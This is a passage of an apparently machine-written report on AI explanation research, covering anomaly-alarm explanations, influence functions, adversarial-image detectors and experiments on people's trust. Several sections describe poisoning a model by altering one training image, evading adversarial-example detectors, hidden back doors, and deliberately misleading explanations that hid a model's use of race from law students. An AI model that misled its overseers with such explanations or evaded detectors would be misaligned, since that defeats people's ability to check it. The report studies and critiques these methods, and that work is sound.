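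The acknowledgement appears to misattribute contract W911NF-11-C-0088 to the institute. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, a 2016 conference paper by Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, seems to list the same number as a DARPA contract. That paper also credits the institute and is the only publication Kumar lists for the grant.

The 2016 paper offers a different way to explain an alarm. A *pattern* is a region of the possible data, such as heavy printing between midnight and five in the morning. The detector compares the share of the real data in the region, P(h), with the share that would fall there if the data were spread evenly, U(h). If a region would hold 2 percent of evenly spread data but holds only 0.1 percent of the real data, the ratio P(h)/U(h) is 0.05. The detector flags any case in a region whose ratio is at or below a chosen threshold.

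The program can explain such an alarm by reporting the rare pattern that set it off. The researchers described explanations for density-based detectors as "less directly tied" to the criterion for an alarm, citing their own feature explanations as an example. The advantage is clearest for their simple detector, which depends on the single rarest pattern. Isolation Forest, a leading detector they used for comparison, combines scores from many patterns, so any one pattern would be only part of the reason for an alarm.

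The paper is mainly about how much data a detector needs, and the researchers did not test the explanations. They proved that this amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns, if that number is finite. In experiments on three benchmarks, performance levelled off after about 1,000 examples.

Another part of the grant dealt with "aliens", the team's name for objects from categories missing from a classifier's training data. In the progress report on Kumar's page, the team described testing conformal prediction, which lets a classifier give several possible labels, or none, when it is uncertain. It worked well on familiar categories. On new ones, random forests became more confident in their wrong answers as the training data grew, and a neural network behaved similarly. The simulated analysts were also random forests, so they might be just as confidently wrong about a threat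 unlike any in their training data.

In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), who also credited the institute, found a way to set an alarm so that it catches a chosen share of the aliens. The method needs a clean set of examples from known categories and an unlabelled mixture in which a known fraction α are aliens. Their example was a survey of freshwater insects in which a scientist examines every specimen that sets off the alarm.

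An anomaly detector gives every example a score. For any score s, let F_0(s) be the share of clean examples that score s or less, and let F_m(s) and F_a(s) be the same shares for the mixture and for the aliens. Nobody can observe F_a directly, because nobody has labelled the aliens. But the mixture consists only of known categories and aliens, so

F_m(s) = (1 − α)F_0(s) + αF_a(s), and therefore F_a(s) = [F_m(s) − (1 − α)F_0(s)] / α.

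Suppose that a tenth of the mixture are aliens, and that 90 percent of the clean examples and 81.5 percent of the mixture score s or less. Then F_a(s) = (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.90)/0.1 = 0.05. An alarm for every score above s would catch 95 percent of the aliens, but would also go off for 10 percent of the ordinary examples.

With limited data these shares are only estimates, so the researchers worked out how many examples are needed for the guarantee to hold. Suppose a user aims to catch 95 percent of the aliens and wants to be 95 percent sure of catching at least 90 percent. If a tenth of the mixture are aliens, the formula requires about 315,000 examples in each set. In practice far fewer were often enough. On five of eight data sets, with between 1,532 and 13,624 examples, the method caught close to 95 percent of the aliens.

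The guarantee limits how many aliens escape detection, but not how many false alarms occur. On the six non-image data sets, between 3.6 and 26.9 percent of ordinary examples set off an alarm, and the rates were higher for images. Overestimating the fraction of aliens keeps the guarantee intact but makes false alarms more common. An overestimate of one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by up to 33.6 points. In a later journal version, Liu and colleagues tested nine ways to estimate the fraction when nobody knows an upper limit for it.

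The guarantee also assumes that future aliens will come from the same source as those in the mixture. Liu and colleagues warned that this makes it unsuitable when an adversary chooses what to send. It is better suited to detecting new species in a river than intruders who adapt to the detector. The alarm also comes without an explanation, so the scientist has to sort the aliens from the false alarms unaided.

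### Learning from the analyst's verdicts

A feature explanation does not change the detector. If the detector keeps flagging night-shift workers, each alarm may come with an accurate explanation and still waste the analyst's time. In the journal version, Siddiqui and colleagues treated this as a separate problem and thought that solving it would probably require feedback from the analyst.

The group was already working on such feedback. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) used an expert's verdicts to adjust a detector so that its outliers came closer to what the expert was looking for. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applied simple yes-or-no verdicts to Isolation Forest, which significantly improved its performance. The aim was to rank real anomalies higher, so that the analyst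 would review fewer false positives before reaching them.

*Feedback Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler way to update the detector and tested it on audit records from real computer systems that a "red team" imitating attackers had broken into. Feedback significantly cut the time needed to find the malicious activity across several attacks and operating systems. This test was more realistic than sorting wine or yeast, but it measured how quickly the threats were found, not whether anyone understood an alarm.

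Siddiqui, Stokes and colleagues (2019) combined explanation and feedback in *Detecting Cyber Attacks Using Anomaly Detection with Explanations and Expert Feedback*. They were responding to complaints that analysts sometimes cannot tell why a detector flagged a computer and may have no way to give the detector feedback when it is wrong.

Combining the two makes the lack of a study on false alarms more serious. If an explanation leads an analyst to confirm a false alarm, the detector will learn from that verdict and may flag more cases like it.

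### Explanations for working security analysts

More recent work on computer security has run into the problem that the Oregon State group left open. One system, *PROVEX*, explains an intrusion detector's alarms by showing which connections between programs and other parts of a computer looked unusual. In one test period, after an attack had ended, the detector flagged some rare but harmless events, such as unusual activity by a maintenance program. According to *PROVEX* (2025), the explanations correctly reflected the detector's reasoning, but the detector was too sensitive, so an explanation "might justify a false positive". An analyst who relied on such an explanation could have reached the wrong verdict.

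Analysts also need good reasons for dismissing an alarm. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) presents a way for language models to assess the reports that security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, write about alerts. One defect it covers is calling an alert a false positive because of a general statement such as "this poses no issue", without supporting details about the system concerned. A measure of how quickly analysts recognise threats would not detect this defect. The paper's human evaluation included only a limited number of practitioners.

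There is still little evidence about how working analysts respond to explanations. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) cites interviews and similar research in which analysts described large numbers of alerts, uneven quality and too little context. It found few experiments on how showing a system's confidence affects whether analysts escalate an alert, especially when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. This is usual in security, where a missed intrusion can do far more damage than an hour spent on a false alarm.

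*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to providing the evidence that the simulated analyst could not. It had 24 participants, 12 of them security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Two senior analysts had decided the correct answers beforehand. Because some alerts were harmless, the researchers could record wrongful accusations as well as missed threats. They also measured how long participants took and how much mental effort they reported.

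The experiment was small, with only 48 verdicts from professional analysts for each style of explanation. It also measured "trust calibration" with questionnaires about trust in automation. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, which a questionnaire alone cannot establish. A better test would compare how often analysts followed the system's correct advice with how often they followed its mistakes.

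## Helping developers find out why a model fails

To repair a model, a developer needs to know where its mistakes come from. Percy Liang's group at Stanford looked in the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked which training examples were most responsible for a given prediction.

They acknowledge a "Future of Life Research Award" and a Microsoft fellowship, which confirms that Liang's grant supported the work. The method was probably not in the original plan, since Liang did not mention tracing predictions to data in the abstract published in the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*.

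### From a prediction back to its training data

Koh and Liang used *influence functions*, a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s, to estimate how deleting a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Measuring this directly means deleting the example and training the model again, which for 55,000 examples would take 55,000 training runs.

A model's *loss* on an example, L, measures how wrong its prediction is. Training searches for the parameters θ₀ that give the lowest average loss, R, over all n training examples. The *gradient* of a loss, written ∇, gives the rate at which it changes as each parameter moves. Now give one training example z a little extra weight, ε, and follow what happens:

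1. The parameters settle at a new minimum, where the gradients balance: ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0.
2. If ε is small, the parameters have moved only a short distance, Δ. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum, so at the new one it is roughly HΔ. Here H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. Therefore HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
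4. Removing the example means changing its weight by −1/n, which moves the parameters by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on the test case gives the predicted change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The last factor is the training example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the other examples constrain them strongly. The gradient of the test loss measures how much that change affects the prediction in question. The example was helpful if the result is positive, meaning that removing the example would make the prediction worse, and harmful if the result is negative.

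Suppose a model predicts how many minutes late a robot will be. Its only parameter, θ, is the delay it predicts for every journey. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the true delay. The ten journeys in its training data were late by 5 minutes on average, so θ₀ = 5. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1. A new delivery is 2 minutes late, which gives a test loss of ½ × 3² = 4.5 and a gradient of 5 − 2 = 3. One of the training journeys was 14 minutes late, and its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing this journey will change the test loss by (1/10) × 3 × 1 × (−9) = −2.7.

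In this case retraining is easy. The other nine journeys average 4 minutes, so the test loss becomes ½ × 2² = 2, a change of −2.5. The estimate is slightly off because it assumes the loss changes in a straight line, which is true only for a tiny change in weight.

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, too many to compute and invert. Koh and Liang avoided this by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient directly. They did this once per test case, after which each training example needed only a dot product. A harder problem is that the derivation assumes the loss has a single lowest point and the model has reached it, and deep networks generally meet neither condition.

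### Removing examples and retraining

The formula was meant to predict, without retraining, how removing a training example would change the test loss. Koh and Liang tested it by removing examples one at a time, retraining, and comparing the actual change with the predicted one.

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets the formula's assumptions, and trained it on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For one misread digit, they tested the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, and the predictions closely matched the actual changes. They then trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 2,616 parameters, and stopped before it had fully converged. They had to add a "damping" term to make its Hessian usable. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual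 changes was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. The third model, a support vector machine, has a loss function with a sharp corner where the derivatives do not exist. The formula considerably overestimated the changes until they smoothed the corner for the calculation, which raised the correlation to 0.95.

Retraining tests whether an explanation is faithful without relying on anyone's opinion. An influence score is an estimate of how much the loss on a prediction would rise or fall if the model had been trained without a particular example. Retraining can show that the estimate is wrong, however sensible the example looks to a person, and it can also confirm an explanation that people would reject. In another experiment, Koh and Liang studied a network that had correctly recognised a fish, and calculated that some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. A user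 might rate that explanation poorly, but the rating would not show whether it was true.

The test covers how training shaped the model, but not how the finished network turns an image into a label, which needs separate tests. Koh and Liang also retrained only for the examples with the highest scores, and they restarted the convolutional network from its existing parameters instead of from scratch.

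### Four children and some mislabelled email

To show what a developer could do with the scores, Koh and Liang damaged two data sets and tried to find the damage. The first contained records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals, and the model predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not been, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

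The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when the researchers picked one misclassified child and computed the influence of every training patient, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

For the second case, the researchers took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam and reversed a random tenth of the labels. They had no separate test cases, so they estimated each email's influence on the model's loss for that same email. A high score means that the model would do much worse on the email if it had not trained on it, as one would expect when a wrong label conflicts with the other emails. They then simulated a person who checked emails in order of influence and corrected the wrong labels. This repaired the data with fewer checks than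 going in order of loss or at random.

The results are useful, but the researchers had planted both faults and knew what to look for. No working developer took part, and the readmission case was favourable because so few children remained. Koh and Liang acknowledged that the formula depends on the model not changing much, and they did not resolve how to measure the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

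The scores also expose a weakness that an attacker could use. Koh and Liang targeted 591 test images one at a time, and for 57 percent of them they could reverse a network's prediction by altering a single training image too slightly for a person to notice. They suggested that developers use influence to measure how vulnerable a model is to such tampering.

All of this is useful to someone who can see and correct the training data. Koh and Liang also mentioned that end users should get explanations, but a patient whom the model had wrongly marked for readmission could do little with the records of four children, and might have no right to see them.

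### Fragile estimates and a different question

The convolutional network in the 2017 tests was tiny. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined whether the estimates would still match retraining in larger networks. They mostly used Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the estimates rank the training examples in the same order as retraining does, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

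For the MNIST image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 with a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also made a difference, raising the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 for a small network that classified irises. For several deep networks, the correlation was higher on CIFAR-10, another collection of images, than on MNIST. It also varied between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 with the small MNIST network, so a developer who had checked the method on one prediction could not assume that it would work on the next.

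On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both of the test images the researchers tried. However, the standard of comparison was unreliable at this scale. When they trained the original model a little longer without removing any photographs, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A shift of that size could easily hide the effect of one missing photograph, so it is unclear how much errors in the estimates contributed to the low correlations.

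Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the estimate and ordinary retraining:

- Retraining starts from fresh random parameters and may arrive at a different solution, while the estimate starts from the trained model.
- The damping term keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones, and retraining has no such restraint.
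- Developers usually stop training early, so some of the change after retraining comes from the additional training and has nothing to do with the missing example.

Two further sources of error, the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse of the Hessian, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The researchers concluded that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a question that people had not meant to ask. They called that answer the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

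D(θ, θ₀) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term measures how far the model's outputs on the training data have changed. The second reduces the weight of example z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters, with strength λ. The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if one example counted for less and everything else stayed as close to the same as possible.

Bae and colleagues argued that this is still good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a developer who plans to delete some data and retrain, because the estimate can be close to the PBRF but far from the actual result. The reinterpretation also makes later accuracy figures harder to compare. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, compares its estimates with the PBRF rather than with the results of retraining. A good score is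 evidence that the estimates match a hypothetical adjustment, so a developer would still need to check the effect of actually removing the group.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) accepted the same reinterpretation when they extended the method to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They replaced the Hessian with a damped approximation that is always invertible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original 2017 version performs poorly in practice.

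### Training-data attribution in 2025 and 2026

Influence functions are now part of a larger field, training-data attribution, and some of its recent methods again use retraining as the standard. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the influence exactly instead of approximating it from the finished model. Their method works backwards through the whole training run and calculates how each update passed on the effect of each example. They also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data to measure each example's effect on one particular model, whereas earlier methods could only predict the average behaviour of models trained in the same way.

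The researchers tested MAGIC by repeatedly removing a random 1 percent of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against about 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where the older methods did no better than guessing. Those older methods included the one Grosse and colleagues had used.

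Explaining one prediction this accurately takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the estimates get worse as the share of removed data rises towards 20 percent. The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have small, regular effects. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training were often enough for this, but the method then cannot account for any data the model saw during those steps.

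Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation developers need to explain many predictions at once. A single backward pass can measure a weighted combination of several predictions, and a limited number of well-chosen combinations is enough to estimate the training data's influence on all of them. Their estimates outperformed the alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

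Methods that need less computation also follow the training run but approximate its steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that these methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation for GPT-2, an older language model, from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, a newer model, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The corrected estimates still became less accurate with larger steps and longer training.

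The exact method can also fail over a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to the full training of an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent, and 45 percent of the scores were unusable. Limiting the growth produced a complete set of scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

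The accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the researchers changed the random seed or the training settings, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Patterns among kinds of data did carry over. For example, worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate test, the researchers removed all the worked examples from a later part of training, and the model solved none of 200 new problems. When they removed the same amount of data at random, it solved 148. The format may partly explain this effect, because the worked examples had the same layout as the test problems. A developer can therefore learn something general about a kind of data, but should not expect the block that caused a fault in one model to cause it in the next.

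A developer also has to work out why the influential data mattered. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that a pattern people can understand may not be what the model depended on. They discuss a study in which Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small language model less toxic. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent, because the scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd fragments in harmless text. After the researchers separated the toxic passages from the rest and suppressed them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

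Even if the scores pass the retraining test, the person reading them can draw the wrong conclusion. An auditor who used them to trace a concealed goal would face the same risk. The conclusion needs a separate test, such as changing the data accordingly and retraining the model.

### A warning without a reason

Influence functions are useful once a developer has noticed a failure, whereas Fuxin Li's project at Oregon State University was meant to give a warning while the network was running. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) built a detector for *adversarial examples*, images that someone has manipulated, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Li and Li credited two Future of Life grants.

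An image-recognition network passes an image through a series of layers, each applying many filters. Li and Li collected simple statistics on the filters' outputs, such as the highest, lowest and middle values, and trained a classifier for each layer to separate normal images from manipulated ones. The first classifier clears plainly normal images and sends the rest to the second, and so on.

The detector classified 83.4 percent of images correctly when it used the layers of AlexNet, an early deep network, and 90.7 percent with the deeper VGG-16. It reached 97.3 percent on images made by a manipulation method it had not trained on, but these looked nothing like natural photographs and were easier to spot. In the progress report that Kumar reproduces, Li's team reported an "area under the curve" of more than 96 percent. This is the chance that the detector scores a random manipulated image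 as more suspicious than a random normal one. Marquart (2017) called the same figure "accuracy" in *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, an article for the institute's website, and a reader would take that to mean the share of images classified correctly.

A network can use the warning to decide whether to answer. Under Li and Li's rule, it answers only if the expected penalty for answering is lower than the penalty for declining. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for declining, and the network is wrong on 10 percent of normal images and all manipulated ones. If the chance of manipulation is 20 percent, the expected penalty for answering is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, so the network should decline. In a trial on equal numbers of normal and manipulated images, this approach made the remaining answers more accurate, but the network also declined to classify some normal images.

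Liang's grant included work with a similar purpose. In the interview on his grant page, he said that a system asked how many painkillers to take should admit when it does not know. Kumar lists a 2016 paper by Khani and colleagues on programs that translate sentences into logical form. Under certain assumptions, their method guarantees that the program either gives the right translation or abstains.

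A developer can't learn from a warning or an abstention why the network failed. Li and Li came closest to finding a reason when they blurred the manipulated images slightly, by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. The correct label then appeared among the network's top five predictions for 73 percent of the images, up from almost none. They inferred that such networks rely too heavily on very small areas of a picture, which a developer could try to change.

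These results came from images designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. Li and Li had already given up an earlier detector that was more than 99 percent accurate, because an attacker who knew about it could evade it. They expected the new one to be harder to attack, but Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors they tested, including Li and Li's. The published experiments also used only deliberate manipulations, so they give little idea of whether the detector would stop accidental errors, such as Li's example of a robot that drives into a wall because it mistakes the wall for an object it is trying to fetch.

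## Judging an explanation by people's reactions

Ten months after the Future of Life Institute announced its awards, Dietterich gave his talk on open questions in transparency research, including how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. He spoke at a weekend workshop in Berkeley, part of the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, ran the series with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

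One slide described an "explanation paradox". In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Buyers demanded an "explanation facility", but by Dietterich's account nobody used it. He added that people will trust a system after very little experience with it, perhaps because they overestimate how general its knowledge is, or because they assume it works from broad principles when it has memorised thousands of cases. If he was right, the demand for explanations is poor evidence that people will use them to check anything.

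Dietterich also asked how to keep explanations "faithful to the actual mechanism of the system". He suggested looking at what a person can do with an explanation. A developer might pause the program at a step the explanation mentions, or change a feature and watch what happens. An end user might delete a feature that should not count, and the classifier should then change in the right way. This is difficult because the explanation only approximates the classifier, so a sensible edit to the explanation may not produce a sensible change in the classifier. Some of what a system has learned may also have no short description, and an explanation brief enough to please people would then leave something out.

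Dietterich also worried about generality. He wanted tests of whether similar inputs use similar components and produce similar outputs, and he wanted to ensure that a system had "no hidden back doors", which are concealed triggers that make a system behave differently. A user who never encounters such a trigger has no reason to complain.

Dietterich's list of possible measures began with "User satisfaction (??)", the only item with question marks. The others were whether people act appropriately on an explanation, whether they learn when to trust the system, and whether they can predict what it will do, including when it will ask for help. Choosing a measure was also a problem outside his project. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) wrote that objective criteria are difficult to identify and that transparency can do harm in some settings.

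### Five measures that can disagree

Researchers have since used versions of all these measures. It helps to divide trust into what people say and what they do, which gives five:

- *Satisfaction* is how good, clear or sufficient people say an explanation is.
- *Stated trust* is how much people say they trust the system, usually on a questionnaire.
- *Calibrated trust* is relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.
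- *Ability to predict the system* is how well people can forecast its output in a new case, or after a change to the input.
- *Quality of the joint decision* is how often the person and the system together reach the right answer, ideally compared with how each does alone.

Satisfaction and stated trust are opinions, while researchers can mark the other three against a correct answer. Even those three can give conflicting results. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80. Without explanations, a person follows 56 of the 80 correct recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 10 wrong ones also produces right answers, so the person gets 56 + 10 = 66 right. With explanations, the person follows 72 of the correct recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones, and gets 72 + 2 = 74 right.

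The joint decisions have improved, but calibration is much worse. The person now follows 90 percent of the advice whether it is right or wrong, and does better only because the system is usually right. Following all of the advice would have been better still, with 80 right answers.

### What the grantees measured

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) criticises research on explanation for relying too heavily on users' opinions. The table applies this criticism to the main studies by the 2015 grantees and their students, including some whose link to the grants is uncertain.

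| Work | Who judged | What the researchers measured | Which of the five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route narrations, Veloso's group | Nobody | Words and numbers in each narration | None |
| Dialogue about routes, Veloso's group | 7 people | Whether a new narration matched what the person wanted | Satisfaction |
| Lights on the robot, Veloso's group | 42 video viewers, 60 passers-by | Correct answers about the robot, ratings of trust, help at the elevator | Stated trust, and something close to prediction |
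| Heat maps, Selvaraj's thesis | Nobody | How much of the classifier's confidence the chosen pixels restored | None |
| Feature explanations, Dietterich's group | Simulated analysts | Features needed to recognise an anomaly | A substitute for decision quality |
| Influence functions, Liang's group | Nobody | Agreement with retraining, planted faults found | None |
| Warnings about manipulated images, Li's group | Nobody | Share of images classified correctly as normal or manipulated | None |

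The charge fits the dialogue study fairly well, but it fits the lights study only in part, because Baraka and Veloso also set a quiz with right answers and counted the people who helped the robot. The quiz questions were about what the robot was doing at that moment, or why, so they did not quite test whether people could predict what it would do next.

In the other five studies, no person judged an explanation. Some used demanding tests of another kind, such as retraining a model to check an influence score. None of the studies in the table measured calibrated trust, although Dietterich had put it on his list. A fairer complaint about most of this work is that the researchers did not find out how people would use the explanations.

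### Explanations that a person might have given

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), which was not part of the grant round, comes much closer to the approach the critics have in mind. It proposed that a machine should explain its behaviour as if a human had performed it. People often cannot say exactly why they did something, so they make up a plausible reason when asked, and others generally accept it. Ehsan and colleagues wanted machines to do the same for non-experts. They wrote that a rationalization "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", though it should still give some insight into what the machine is doing.

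Their test case was *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of actions and remarks. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate many similar remarks. They then trained a neural network of the kind used in machine translation. It took the state of the game before a move, the move and the state afterwards as input, and produced a sentence.

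On three maps, between 69 and 80 percent of the network's sentences matched the grammar rule for the situation, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always using the most common rule. This tests whether the sentence suits the scene. The network's input contains nothing about how the game-playing program chose its move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation.

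In the second experiment, 53 people imagined sheltering under a dome while robots fetched their food. They watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalizations, another announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed the numerical values of its options. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with what each expressed. The rationalizing robot ranked highest and the numerical robot lowest, and all the differences were statistically significant.

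The numbers probably came closest to showing how the program actually chose its moves, but people liked them least. The rationalizing robot's sentences came from a model of what human players say, yet one participant said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another felt able to get into its mind.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that rationalizations might need to be supplemented where accuracy matters, and planned to study how inaccurate the rationalizations could become before people lost confidence. The follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied the information given to the network to produce different styles of rationale. The approach could suit a game or a household helper, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a robot is safe, because the network could produce the same friendly sentences for a robot with a dangerous fault as for a sound one.

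### Explanations with no content

In 1978, the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had already found that people would accept "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but adds nothing, when a request was small. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), raising the stakes removed the effect of empty reasons but not of informative ones. This suggests that people were not paying much attention when the stakes were low.

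Eiband and colleagues brought the idea to AI in 2019 with a system that recommended healthy choices. Shymanski and colleagues report that real and empty explanations increased people's trust in the system by the same amount. People may also trust a system that gives no reason at all. In Springer, Hollis and Whittaker's *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), some people came to trust an algorithm that the researchers presented as intelligent, although its responses were random. This fits Dietterich's remark about how little experience people need to trust a system.

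More information can also reduce trust. In a 2016 study of an algorithm that graded students' work, Kizilcec found that explaining the grading procedure tended to raise trust, but adding details of the calculation lowered it. A designer who wanted the highest trust score would have explained only the procedure. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. Rules, pictures and ordinary language all raised total scores on a trust questionnaire.

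Shymanski and colleagues compared opinions with performance directly. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Each participant practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. A third received no explanation. Another third received an empty one, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person. The rest received a useful one, for example that this person will live a long time and should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help, with a bonus that depended on accuracy.

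In the test, people who had received useful explanations made choices that were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 years for those who had received none. Useful explanations significantly reduced the error compared with empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they did not significantly reduce the error but led to significantly higher bonuses. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty.

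The other ratings were less clear. The researchers had expected people to prefer an empty explanation to none, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session. The researchers also could not establish whether people saw more explanatory power in the useful explanations than in the empty ones. People who rated explanatory power more highly tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. However, everyone filled in the survey after the test, so people who felt they had done well may have rated the explanations more generously.

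The explanations in this study taught people about pensions, and the researchers wrote them by hand, so the experiment is better evidence about teaching a task than about revealing how a model works. Shymanski and colleagues also cite two studies that complicate the idea that any text will do. In one, by Nourani and colleagues, meaningful and meaningless heat maps affected people's confidence differently. In the other, by Chromik and colleagues, people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on it. Questionnaire results may therefore depend on whether people have just had to use what they think they know.

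### A biased model that law students approved

An empty explanation gives people no basis for judging a system, but a misleading one can give them a reason to approve a system they would reject if they saw how it worked. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built misleading explanations for a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

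1. They showed 47 law students the 37 features in a set of American bail records and asked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out. The students most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.
2. They built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two features that the students wanted.
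3. They wrote three sets of if-then rules as explanations of the model. Each set agreed with the model's predictions in 97 to 99 percent of cases.
4. They showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
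| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted features, without race or gender | 88% |

The misleading rules can match the model's predictions because features are correlated. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model flags a case when x₂ is at least 0, but the explanation gives the rule as x₁ being at least 0. The explanation predicts every decision correctly but names the wrong feature. If x₂ is race and x₁ is a proxy for it, a reader would conclude that the model ignores race.

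The experiment is small, with about ten students per group. The researchers called the students "domain experts", although only 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. Still, the differences between groups are very large, and they appeared even though the researchers had warned participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The students answered an overseer's question, whether to put a model into use. Their stated trust was a very poor guide to that decision. A test of whether they could predict the model's output would also have been a poor guide, because the misleading rules predicted it almost perfectly. Another six students could explore different explanations, including how the model treated people of different races and genders, and only one of them trusted the model. That group is too small to establish much, but the result suggests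 that people may do better when they can choose what to ask.

### Agreeing with a system when it is wrong

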